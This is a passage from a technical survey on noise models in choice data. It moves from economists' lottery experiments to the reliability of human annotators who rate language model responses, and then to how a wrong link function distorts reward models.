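One prediction that motivated the model has some independent support. Bruner (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, first measured people's risk aversion and then offered them ten pairs of lotteries with equal average prizes. Among risk-averse subjects, 76% chose the less risky lottery at least seven times out of ten, compared with 96% of very risk-averse subjects. A constant-variance model could also produce this result if each person had a suitable noise scale, so the result doesn't support contextual utility specifically.

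The model makes no special allowance for pairs in which one option is plainly better. Dan's third choice has the same range as the other two, so under the model he still gets it wrong 22% of the time. Wilcox handles such pairs separately by assuming that people recognize the better lottery and fail to choose it only through lapses.

### Predicting choices among new prizes

Wilcox tested the models on Hey and Orme's data. Each pair of lotteries used three of the four prizes, and the experiment repeated the same probabilities with each set of three. Only the prizes changed between sets, so if a model fails to carry over from one set to another, the change in prizes is the reason.

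He combined four noise models with two theories of preference, expected utility and rank-dependent utility. Rank-dependent utility replaces probabilities with decision weights, so that people can, for instance, give a small chance of the best prize more weight than its probability. All the models allowed for lapses and for differences between people. The table gives log-likelihoods for 12,000 choices used for fitting, and for 4,000 choices among £10, £20 and £30 that the models predicted from choices among other prizes.

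| Noise model | Fitted choices, expected utility | Fitted choices, rank-dependent | New prizes, expected utility | New prizes, rank-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | −5,311.4 | −5,207.8 | −2,409.4 | −2,394.8 |
| Ratio of utilities | −5,448.5 | −5,306.5 | −2,373.1 | −2,450.4 |
| Random preferences | −5,348.4 | −5,218.0 | −2,356.6 | −2,335.6 |
| Contextual utility | −5,297.1 | −5,190.4 | −2,302.6 | −2,281.4 |

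The model based on the ratio of utilities is the lottery version of the multiplied-error model that fit Danish drivers' choices so well. It fits the lottery choices worst, so the success of ratios in travel does not carry over to gambles.

On the choices used for fitting, contextual utility scores only 14 to 17 points better than constant variance, and the difference under expected utility could easily be due to chance. The theory of preference matters much more, since moving from expected to rank-dependent utility improves the score by 107 points with contextual noise.

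This order reverses for the new prizes. Replacing constant variance with contextual utility gains 113 points under rank-dependent utility, while replacing expected utility with rank-dependent utility gains only 21 under contextual utility. These choices were hard to predict because subjects had taken the safer lottery in only 38% of them, compared with 76% of the choices used to fit the models. Under both theories, contextual utility predicted the new choices significantly better than each of its rivals.

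The predictions were still poor in absolute terms. The best model assigned a geometric average probability of 56.5% to the lotteries people chose, compared with 55.0% for rank-dependent utility with constant variance and 50% for a coin toss. The result also comes from a single prediction task on 80 people, so it might favour contextual utility for reasons peculiar to those prizes.

Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five noise models and reached the same general conclusion. The noise model may matter far more than the theory of preference for predicting new choices, as opposed to explaining observed ones.

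More persuasive support came from a new experiment. Wilcox (2015) compared a simple logit model with three models in which the noise scale depends on the lotteries: contextual utility, decision field theory, and a model due to Fishburn and Blavatskyy. In decision field theory, which comes from psychology, the noise grows with the spread of the utility differences that the two lotteries can produce. All three models predicted new choices better than logit did. This strengthens the case against constant variance, but it is weaker evidence for dividing by the range in particular, since models that adjust the noise in other ways also improved on logit.

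### Noise that looks like a change of preference

A wrong noise model could lead economists to reject a correct theory of preference. In a famous test of expected utility, people choose between £3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of £4,000, then between a 25% chance of £3,000 and a 20% chance of £4,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Under expected utility, this also divides the utility gap between the options by four but doesn't change which option is better, so anyone who prefers the certain £3,000 in the first pair should prefer the 25% chance of £3,000 in the second.

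Suppose that people follow expected utility with constant logistic noise, and 80% of them take the certain £3,000. Those 4-to-1 odds imply that the expected utilities of the two options differ by 1.39 times the noise scale. Dividing both chances of winning by four cuts the difference to 0.35, and the share choosing the safer lottery falls to 59%. An analyst might conclude from this drop that a fifth of the subjects had contradicted expected utility, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Wilcox calls this a "false common ratio effect" and notes that contextual utility produces it too. Random preferences don't, because each utility curve drawn favors the safer lottery in both pairs or in neither.

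However, symmetric noise can only pull the share towards 50%. Experimenters have often found that a clear majority chooses the certain prize in the first pair and the riskier lottery in the second. For that to happen, either the noise must be skewed or the theory of preference must be wrong.

Buschena and Zilberman (2000) examined how far such conclusions depend on the noise. They measured how similar two lotteries were by the difference between their cumulative distributions, and let the noise variance differ between pairs. Several alternatives to expected utility fitted better than expected utility when the variance was constant, but this advantage disappeared when the variance could differ. Some of the apparent evidence about how people treat probabilities therefore reflected which pairs they find hard to compare.

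Their result doesn't hold everywhere. In Wilcox's analysis, the noise scale varies with the prizes, yet rank-dependent utility still gains 107 points on the fitted choices. Loomes and colleagues' best-fitting model also included rank-dependent utility, though their subjects moved closer to expected utility with experience. Hey and Orme had judged that, even assuming equal variance, the alternatives to expected utility were not clearly better for many of their subjects.

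Tests of prediction favour the simpler theory more strongly. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) compared 16 influential models of risky choice and found it very difficult to improve on simple expected utility when predicting aggregate choices between described lotteries. Rank-dependent utility's gain in Wilcox's prediction task was also small, at 21 points, or about half a point per hundred choices.

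### Tests that disagree about the best noise model

Hakim, who had no stake in contextual utility, compared it with other models of noise in a Danish experiment. The analysis used 36 choices from each person. The other models were constant variance, decision field theory and an adaptation of Swait and Adamowicz's entropy model, in which the noise scale depends on how evenly matched the options are.

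| | Best | Next | Comparison with constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Entropy | Contextual utility | Decision field theory does worse |
| Rank-dependent utility | Decision field theory | Contextual utility and entropy | All three do better |

Contextual utility outperforms constant variance under both theories, in agreement with Wilcox, but it never ranks first. Decision field theory moves from last to first when the theory of preference changes. A ranking of noise models therefore depends on the assumed preferences, just as Buschena and Zilberman's ranking of preference theories depended on the noise. Hakim also used the repeat session to check predictions. Those later choices were hypothetical because subjects received only a fixed fee, so they may have chosen with less care.

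With two options, the entropy model is equivalent to using a different link function. Hakim's best model under expected utility may therefore fit well because of the curve's shape, including its tails, rather than because of unequal variance. This matters because most comparisons of lottery models keep a normal or logistic curve and change only the noise scale. Fitting a robit model with lapses to the same choices would show whether the tails explain the fit.

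Drichoutis and Lusk found more support for contextual utility. Their Greek students each made 20 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to €19.25. Every model scored better with contextual utility than without it on two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. The model that performed best, on both the fitted choices and new ones, was a mixture in which some choices follow expected utility and others follow rank-dependent utility.

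But the better-fitting model's estimates are hard to accept. With contextual utility, the rank-dependent model implied that people were neutral towards risk in money and had decision weights so distorted that they ignored any chance below 20%. Without contextual utility, the same model implied clear risk aversion and almost undistorted probabilities. Hakim's estimates varied less with the noise model. Under expected utility, estimated risk aversion barely changed, while under rank-dependent utility, contextual utility implied less risk aversion than the other noise models did.

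The mixture was even less stable. Without contextual utility, expected utility accounted for 14% of choices under one noise model and 85% under another. In Drichoutis and Lusk's formulation, these two noise models are probit and logit, whose curves almost coincide over most of the range. Such a small change in the curve should not reverse the conclusion, so 20 choices per person were probably too few to tell the two kinds of chooser apart. Drichoutis and Lusk conclude more broadly that estimates of risk preference depend heavily on the assumed noise, but that dependence may partly reflect the small data set.

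People's tastes may also drift between sessions. The 2022 comparison of 16 models found that fitted models matched people's choices better than people's own earlier choices did. Models of choices between described lotteries also carried over poorly from one session to the next for the same participants. A model fitted to one session can capture the tastes a person happened to have that day. If tastes drift, some of the switching that experimenters count as noise reflects temporary preferences, which are closer to draws from the urn than to errors in calculation. Repeating some questions within a session and others a week later would show how much of the switching comes from drift.

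Recent theory explains some of this variation through the utility function instead of the error term. Honda and Sun (2024, revised March 2026) extend expected utility by letting a person use different utility functions for different lotteries, so that attitudes to risk depend on the context. Wilcox notes that his own model can be read in a similar way, with constant noise and a utility function rescaled for each new set of prizes.

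## Which findings hold for people who rate language model outputs?

Unlike travellers and shoppers, paid annotators choose on behalf of other people, under written rules about what makes a good response, and lose nothing if they pick the worse one. They also read far more, since they may have to compare two essays or two computer programs, while a driver in a route survey compares a few numbers. People in lottery experiments answer many related questions, some of them twice, but most annotators see one pair of responses to a prompt, and see it only once.

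These differences could increase or reduce the noise. Shared rules should reduce differences in taste, while long texts and the lack of consequences for mistakes should lead to more slips. We can't work out the net effect from surveys of commuters, so each finding needs evidence from annotators.

The most useful data come from several people judging the same pair, or one person judging it twice, but such data are scarce. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many open data sets each annotator rates a different set of responses, so disagreement can't be measured. In MultiPref, by contrast, two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked for three to five judgments of each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) keeps that design and adds rules for particular tasks, under which annotators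 mark down answers in the wrong language and consider whether code has enough comments. They may check facts but may not consult a language model. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart.

Two other collections are larger or show raters more answers at a time. In PRISM, people write a prompt and rate up to four answers on one screen. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or call a tie.

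| Data | Size | Judgments per pair | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 4 | Five-point scale with a tie |
| Wang and colleagues | 7,118 pairs after filtering | 3 to 5 | Six-point scale, no tie |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 972 judgments and 75 repeats | 1, or 2 from the same person | Five-point scale with a tie |
| PRISM | 7,990 sets of two to four answers | 1 | Slider from 1 to 100 |
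| Chatbot Arena | 1.8 million votes | 1 | Win, loss or tie |

### Why one pair per prompt cannot show the shape of the noise

Suppose a developer has one pair of responses for each prompt and, generously, thousands of labels on each pair. The developer then knows the share $p_i$ of annotators who prefer the first response to prompt $i$. Take any link function $F$ that rises steadily from 0 to 1. A flexible reward model can fit all the shares exactly by setting

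$$r(x_i, y_{i1}) - r(x_i, y_{i2}) = F^{-1}(p_i)$$

for every prompt, for instance by giving each second response a score of zero. No response appears in two pairs, so these equations can never conflict. The next table shows the score gaps that reproduce the same shares under three links.

| Share preferring the first response | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
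| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 3.08 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 31.8 |

The models differ in the relative sizes of the gaps as well as in their units. Under the logistic link, the gap that produces a 99% share is about twice the gap that produces a 90% share. Under the Cauchy link, it is ten times as large. All three models fit the labels perfectly, so we can't determine which is right by collecting more of this data.

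A third response to the same prompt changes this, because the gaps must then add up. Four responses give six pairs but only three free gaps, which leaves three checks on the link. Some older data have this structure, such as OpenAI's summarization data from 2020, which contain about eight comparisons for each source text.

Real reward models are less flexible than the argument assumes. A network has to give similar scores to similar texts, so two link functions could predict new labels with different accuracy even if each prompt had only one pair of outputs. But that comparison would test both the link function and how the network generalizes, without separating them. With only one label per pair, the developer also has only the network's estimate of the share of labels that would favor each output.

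A tie option provides some further information. Suppose annotators call a tie whenever the utility gap, noise included, is smaller than a threshold $\eta$. With a symmetric link, the first response wins with probability $F(d-\eta)$ and loses with probability $F(-d-\eta)$, so that

$$F^{-1}(P_{\text{win}}) + F^{-1}(P_{\text{loss}}) = -2\eta$$

for every pair. If $F$ is the right link, close pairs and lopsided pairs give the same threshold. With a logistic link and a threshold of 0.5, an evenly matched pair produces 38% wins and 38% losses, and a pair with a gap of 2 produces 82% and 8%. An analyst who assumed normal noise would calculate a threshold of 0.31 from the even pair and 0.26 from the other, and could conclude that the normal link was wrong.

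This check assumes that the threshold is the same for every pair, and that assumption fails in Chatbot Arena. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted standard tie models with a single threshold to 1.37 million votes, and the errors in the predicted ties exceeded 10%. The best model that let the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots roughly halved the error for ties on held-out votes.

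No published study seems to have fitted rival link functions to human labels of language model responses. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 statistical models, all of which use the logistic curve for wins and losses. They note that analysts usually prefer the logistic distribution to the normal because its heavier tails fit real data better, but the work they cite for this covers paired comparisons in general, not chatbots. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, warn that rankings from the Bradley-Terry model can be biased if its link is wrong. Like Kallus, they avoid assuming a link, which is sensible but leaves the shape of annotators' noise an open question.

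### Disagreement, inconsistency and carelessness

*DMoERM* (2024) says annotators usually agree 60% to 75% of the time, citing data sets from 2019 to 2023. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs where annotators could also call a tie. Two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time if ties weren't allowed, so even nearly 80% agreement leaves a lot of noise.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements most heavily and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgments. They then kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair. After they also dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three judgments were far apart and the 22% on which the three averaged out to no preference, kappa rose to 0.878.

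They take this as a sign of reliable data, but keeping the three most similar judgments would produce agreement even among people who guess. Suppose every annotator tosses a coin to decide which response is "slightly better". With three annotators, all three judgments agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, the three most similar judgments agree 62.5% of the time, and with five they always do. So 0.489 is the better guide to how people judge.

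Low agreement can mean that annotators value different things or that they judge carelessly, and collecting more labels per pair doesn't show which. If 70% of all judgments favour response A, four annotators drawn at random all choose A 24% of the time and split evenly 26% of the time. These figures are the same whether each annotator chooses A 70% of the time or 70% of annotators always choose A and the rest never do.

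Asking the same person again does separate the two. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the 10 people who returned preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If their two answers were independent, they picked their usual favourite about 80% of the time. They switched in 32% of comparisons, slightly above the 15% to 30% that is common for choices between lotteries. The 32% may slightly overstate the noise, because people could call a tie the second time, which the analysis counted as a switch.

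The result is striking because the conditions favoured consistency. Participants judged answers to their own past questions, so they did not have to guess what somebody else would want. The researchers had also used a language model to select pairs that differed substantially. But 75 comparisons give a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, and 10 people who agreed to come back are not a representative sample of annotators.

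Two people with identical tastes who each independently picked the better response 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pairs, which is in the middle of the usual range for agreement between annotators. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but inconsistency within people could account for much of the disagreement that developers see, so a split vote doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in values.

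Some disagreement lasts, however. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and saw some pairs again much later with the order reversed. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, but agreement between annotators was much lower. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators were consistently applying different standards. Judging similarity differs from judging preference, but both require reading two responses and deciding which differences matter.

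An experiment in *DMoERM* points to both causes. Three annotators chose which text they preferred in pairs of creative texts. For another group of pairs, they first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic. They agreed more on the single qualities than on overall preference, as we would expect if people see the same merits but weigh them differently. Scoring the qualities first also raised agreement on the overall preference. Since scoring is unlikely to have changed the annotators' values, some of the original disagreement probably came from hasty reading.

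MultiPref would allow a similar check on individual judgments, because annotators rate helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. An annotator who prefers response A on all three but chooses B overall has probably made a mistake. Two annotators who agree on all three but choose different responses overall either weigh the three differently or care about something else, such as style.

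Averages over many annotators can be reliable even when the individuals are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 between their overall results. With enough labels, people who change their minds a third of the time would produce averages this stable.

### Heavy tails and lapses

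Annotators lapse, but nobody has tested whether their noise also has heavy tails. The best test would be to have them compare many pairs in which one response is obviously better, such as a correct response and an irrelevant one. Existing evidence comes from a handful of checks and one fitted lapse rate.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, some of the pairs that annotators rated for similarity were two identical responses, so the correct rating was the highest one. In the second round, annotators gave that rating in 15 of 16 cases. With one error in 16, the true error rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 30%.

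In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) fitted a choice model with lapses to PRISM, treating each person's top-rated answer as their choice. The estimated lapse rate was 0.12. If people choose at random 12% of the time, a clearly worse answer wins 6% of choices between two answers. In the route survey described earlier, people picked a clearly worse road 2.8% of the time.

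The estimate of 0.12 probably overstates carelessness. The model assumes logit noise of the same size for everyone, so an unusual taste or a heavy-tailed error can also look like a lapse. People also gave two or more answers the same top rating in 482 of the 7,990 sets, and the analysis counted the tied answer that came first on the screen as their choice. The model allows for people preferring particular positions, which should absorb some of the effect of these ties, but not necessarily all.

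Most published preference data have already had their tails removed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments, or 16%, because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. *LLMAdBench* also uses only labels that pass quality checks. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pair with judgments of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where −3 means that the first response is much better and 3 that the second is. They drop the −3 as an outlier and then exclude the pair because the other three judgments are still too far apart. This is reasonable for training a reward model, but a study of heavy tails would need observations like the −3.

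Chatbot Arena offers the closest thing to a test of the logistic link, since its visitors have compared 129 models in thousands of combinations. Bakshi and colleagues calculated the log-odds that one model in each pair beats the other, once from their direct contests and once from their results against shared opponents. If the logistic link holds, the first estimate should rise with the second at a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for models from different laboratories.

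Heavier tails would have the clearest effect on models of nearly equal strength. Suppose two such models each beat a shared opponent 75% of the time. The slope would then be 1 under a logistic link, 0.94 under a normal link, 1.15 under a $t$ link with two degrees of freedom and 1.5 under a Cauchy link. The observed slope was 1.08 in the 20% of pairs with the closest scores. This is weak evidence of tails slightly heavier than logit's, because the prediction depends on how strong the opponents are, and pooling voters with different amounts of noise would have the same effect as heavier tails.

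The logit formula doesn't fit these votes exactly either. Their variance around its predictions is 1.71 times what chance would produce. In a later release the ratio was only 1.13, but that release has a thirteenth as many votes, and small errors in a model are harder to detect with fewer votes.

Even from a perfect logistic fit to Arena votes, we would learn little about the noise in one person's comparison of two responses. If voters never made a mistake and one of two models wrote the better answer to 75% of prompts, the votes would still split 75 to 25. Arena scores average over prompts, so most of the noise around them may come from which prompts visitors typed. A reward model, by contrast, scores each response to a given prompt, so its noise comes only from the annotators.

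### Skew and the order of responses

There is no direct evidence on whether annotators' errors are skewed. Most labels come from comparing two responses, where an error distribution and its mirror image give the same choice probabilities, so these labels can't show the direction of skew. PRISM includes sets of three and four responses, which could in principle show it, but no one appears to have checked.

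Bakshi and colleagues used PRISM to study a related question: how adding a near-copy of an answer affects people's choices. The near-copy should take votes mainly from the answer it resembles, which improves the odds of an unrelated answer against that one. If people's ratings followed a normal distribution, which has no skew, the log-odds should shift by 0.20 when the similar answers come from two versions of one model. The actual shift was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.44. The choices are therefore consistent with normal ratings, but the interval is wide enough to be consistent with substantial skew as well.

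Ratings alone can't show the shape of the noise in people's choices. Slider scores can be skewed because people bunch their ratings near the top of the scale, and stretching that part of the scale would remove the skew without changing any choice.

The order of responses creates a different asymmetry. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The simplest way to model this is to add a constant $b$ to the utility gap, as Frauen and colleagues do when they describe the Bradley-Terry model:

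$$P(\text{first over second}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1 - r_2 + b)}}$$

$b$ would have to be about −0.13, or slightly further from zero, to reproduce the two percentages. That lowers the first response's share from 50% to about 47% when the responses are evenly matched, but only from 88% to 87% when the first leads by 2. The effect should therefore appear mainly in close pairs, and the "slightly better" judgments are consistent with this. They favoured the second response by 18.5% to 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point gap.

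Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may remember the later response more vividly, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness scores somewhat support the second explanation, because the second response scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. But annotators gave those scores in the same session, so memory could have affected them too. Showing each pair in both orders, or at least randomizing the order as *LLMAdBench* did, would separate the two explanations.

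A constant preference for one position shifts the link sideways but doesn't skew the noise. If the link is symmetric and every pair appears in both orders, the favoured position has an advantage at every utility gap, and the advantage shrinks as the gap grows. With skewed noise, one position could have the advantage when the gap is small and the other when it is large. Wang and colleagues' annotators favoured the second response both when their stated preference was slight and when it was stronger, so there is no sign of such a reversal, though the strength of a stated preference is only a rough guide to the utility gap.

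### Similar responses, ties and difficulty

The amount of noise does vary between comparisons in Chatbot Arena. Bakshi and colleagues allowed the slope of the logit curve to depend on how closely two models are related:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' scores and $k_{ij}$ is 1 for models from different laboratories. A higher $k_{ij}$ means less noise. The next table gives the estimates from 1.14 million votes without ties.

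| Pair of models | $k$ | 95% interval | Reduction in the noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 27% |
| Two sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 21% |
| Two generations from one laboratory | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 11% |

For example, the larger Llama 3 model beats the smaller one in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive contests, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. In a newer, smaller release, the three values of $k$ were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. The result also held under many changes to the analysis, including separate scores for each week and for each of 20 prompt topics.

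This agrees with the economists' finding that people choose more consistently when they face fewer trade-offs. Two versions of one model tend to share their strengths and weaknesses, so a voter has fewer trade-offs to make. Thurstone's law also predicts this result for two specimens whose fluctuations are correlated. PRISM measures that correlation more directly. After adjustment for each model's average, ratings of two versions of one model correlated at 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models.

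The extra precision could arise because differences between voters cancel out, even if no individual voter is more precise. For example, some voters may like long lists of bullet points and others hate them. This difference in taste adds noise when only one of the two models writes such lists, and cancels out when both do. To explain a $k$ of 1.37 by themselves, such differences between voters or prompts would have to make up 47% of the noise variance for unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the Arena votes can't distinguish this explanation from less noise within each vote.

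Surface features seem to matter more than content. In the newer release, similarity of wording predicted $k$ so well that knowing which models were related added almost nothing. In the older release, formatting was the best predictor, and knowing which models were related still added something. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both. Voters in the newer release were also 8% less decisive for each standard deviation of difference in length between the answers.

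Developers often collect pairs of responses from one model, so we would most like to know whether the same holds for those pairs. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 177,467 of the summarization comparisons, using a model that scores each summary instead of each system. They estimated a $k$ of 1.17 for two summaries from the same system. But when they fitted the training and validation parts separately, the estimates fell to 1.02 and 1.08, and more similar summaries went with less decisive judgments, the opposite of the Arena pattern. They call the test inconclusive. MultiPref paired its six models by design, which avoids any bias from the way the Arena selects contests, but its estimate of 1.47 for two sizes of one model has an interval from 0.83 to 2.37.

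The evidence that noise differs between individual chatbots is weaker. When Ameli and colleagues gave every chatbot its own noise variance, the error on the votes used for fitting fell from 35.1 to 31.5, but the error on held-out votes rose slightly, from 30.0 to 30.3. When they also let the chatbots' errors be correlated, the error on the fitting votes fell to 17.3, but the held-out error was 30.4. A model with hundreds of free parameters fits chance patterns in the data. By contrast, Bakshi and colleagues used three multipliers, which they tied to family relations in advance, and predicted new contests between related models a little better than plain logit did.

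Ties complicate the picture, because people use them often when they can. Of 4,847 overall judgments by frequent MultiPref annotators that *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examined, 27% were ties. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* the share was 18%. Hey and Orme's subjects, by contrast, rarely declared themselves indifferent between lotteries. Arena voters called a tie in 35% of contests between unrelated models and in 44% of those between two versions of one model. (Ameli and colleagues count only 20.4% overall, probably because they leave out votes that both answers are bad.)

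Near-copies therefore produce more ties and, among the remaining votes, clearer winners. If we count each tie as half a win for each side, $k$ for two versions of a model drops from 1.37 to 1.19. Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. Some of the choices that replace ties may be nearly random, and forced-choice labels would then hide part of the extra precision.

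People are more consistent when they say their preference is strong. In the repeat session of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they stuck to 34 of 46 "much better" judgments (74%) and 17 of 29 "slightly better" ones (59%). With samples this small, the 15-point difference could easily be due to chance. Even a real difference wouldn't show that the noise scale varies, since constant noise reverses small utility gaps more often than large ones.

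Stated strength contains some information about the gap. In Wang and colleagues' data, it correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, though the same annotators gave both in one sitting and would have wanted to be consistent. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested several signs of preference strength by training reward models with them on MultiPref. Using agreement between the four annotators raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points, while using stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

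Response times did not help in the same experiment, although they had helped with choices between snacks and between lotteries, and although Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only within groups of similar pairs. This is probably because MultiPref annotators also had to rate three qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded time covers much more than the decision. The finding that quick choices reveal large gaps therefore remains untested for annotators who only choose.

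It is also unsettled whether longer or more technical prompts make annotators noisier overall. The Arena estimates compare related and unrelated models within a set of prompts, so they don't show whether one set is noisier than another. Hard subjects may bias the labels, whether or not they add noise. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* argues that annotators who lack the knowledge to judge a response give unreliable answers, and that reward models then put too much weight on length and on agreement with the user. Averaging over more annotators doesn't remove a consistent bias towards longer answers.

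### Noisier annotators

Some annotators agree with their colleagues less than others do. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref. It found most of them reliable, but gave less weight to the labels of a sizeable minority. The pattern held for two language models and several starting assumptions.

But reliability in this sense depends on how well a person's labels fit the pattern the model has learned from everyone. An annotator who always prefers the shorter answer, on a panel that mostly prefers longer ones, would get a low reliability score despite being perfectly consistent. The problem of Ann and Ben is worse here. With travellers we couldn't tell strong noise from weak tastes, and with annotators we can also mistake a minority taste for noise.

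Some annotators are plausibly noisier than others, but the evidence for this doesn't separate noise from differences in values. Repeated judgments would separate the two, but there are far too few of them. The 10 people in the repeat session judged seven or eight pairs each, so the standard error on any one person's consistency is about 17 percentage points.

Existing data sets contain enough labels per person for a better study. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counts 189 annotators in MultiPref (*RE-PO* counts more), with an average of about 225 examples each, and roughly 1,000 in HelpSteer2, with about 75 each. If a person agrees with the majority 70% of the time, the standard error of that rate is 3 percentage points with 225 labels and 5 with 75. An analyst could therefore identify the people who often disagree with the majority and check whether they do so in a consistent direction, such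 as always choosing the shorter answer. That would show a taste, whereas disagreements without a pattern are probably due to carelessness.

The same analysis would help explain heavy tails, which can come from pooling choices from careful and careless people. If a few annotators made most of the choices that went against a large majority, pooling would be the better explanation.

Annotators also work much longer than survey respondents. Hess and colleagues found no steady rise in noise over surveys of 8 to 16 choices, but that is weak evidence about someone judging their two-hundredth pair of essays. No comparable test on annotators is known. A data set that recorded when each person judged each pair would be enough to run one, provided that the pairs came in random order.

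## What goes wrong when a reward model assumes the wrong noise?

A reward model that assumes the wrong noise can rank two responses in the wrong order, or rank them correctly but get the size of the gap between them wrong. If one link function holds for every annotator and every pair, choosing the wrong link mainly distorts the gaps. Ranking errors are more likely when annotators have different tastes, or when some pairs get noisier labels than others.

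### Right order, wrong gaps

If 75% of annotators prefer one response to another, every symmetric link gives that response the higher reward, and the choice of link affects only how much higher. The reward gap implied by a 95% share is 2.7 times the gap implied by a 75% share under a logit link, and 6.3 times under a Cauchy link. If the Cauchy link is right, a developer who uses logit will understate large reward gaps relative to small ones.

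Lapses have a similar effect. If annotators answer 10% of comparisons at random and otherwise follow logit, they choose the better response 94.4% of the time when the true gap is 5 and 95.0% of the time when it is 10. The Bradley-Terry model converts these shares into gaps of 2.8 and 2.9, so a response that is twice as far ahead gets almost the same reward.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes an early system for learning from human comparisons, which assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, however large the difference in reward. The usual formula for language models has no such term. But a fixed rate of 10% limits how much agreement the model can predict. Half of the random answers go to each option, so the model can't predict that either will be chosen more than 95% of the time. If annotators are careful enough to exceed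 95% on their clearest choices, no difference in reward fits those choices.

The gaps matter because developers use the rewards to train a language model. A model that maximizes reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from its starting copy ends up writing response $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two prompts each have two responses that the starting copy writes equally often. On the first prompt, 75% of annotators prefer the better response, and on the second, 95% do. With logit rewards and $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes the better responses at those same rates. If the true link is Cauchy, the best policy with the same total drift from the starting copy, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, would write the better response 64% of the time on the first prompt and 98% on the second. Logit rewards therefore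 make the model change too much where annotators were divided and too little where they nearly agreed.

In this example, the logit policy loses only 2% of the improvement in true reward that the best policy achieves at equal drift. The comparison holds drift equal because a wrong link also changes the overall scale of the rewards, which developers can correct by tuning $\beta$. The loss grows as annotators agree more strongly on the clear cases. With a third prompt on which 99% of annotators agree, it's about 8% if the model may drift only slightly.

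In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The result depends only on the order of the rewards, not on the gaps between them.

Even with one common link, though, the estimated order is reliable only if annotators compare the responses directly, or compare every response with every other equally often. Suppose the link is Cauchy and the true rewards of four responses are 0 for D, 1 for C, 2 for A and 2.5 for B. Annotators prefer A to C and C to D 75% of the time, and B to D 88% of the time. If these are the only comparisons, a logit model places A 2.20 above D and B 1.98 above D. It ranks A first, although annotators would prefer B to A in 65% of direct comparisons. Few developers collect such chains for a single prompt, but a reward model combines evidence from many prompts about how much length, accuracy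 or tone is worth, and distorted gaps can make the combined result wrong in the same way.

### How pooling can reverse a ranking

Differences in noise can reverse a ranking even when everyone has the same tastes. Suppose all annotators agree that A is better than C by 1 and B is better than C by 2. Careful annotators, whose logit curve has a slope of 2, compare A with C, and A wins 88% of the time. Careless ones, with a slope of 0.25, compare B with C, and B wins 62% of the time. A model with one noise scale then ranks A far ahead of B. Assigning pairs to annotators at random prevents this, because the same mix of people judges every pair and the average of their curves serves as a common link function. Random assignment doesn't help if B and C are harder to compare than A and C.

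Differences in taste are harder to deal with. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example with two kinds of user. Of all users, 70% value a response at 1 unit more than its rival, and 30% value it at $M$ units less. With $M = 4$, the response is worse by 0.5 on average. But the share of choices in its favour is

$$0.7 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} + 0.3 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{4}} = 51.7\%$$

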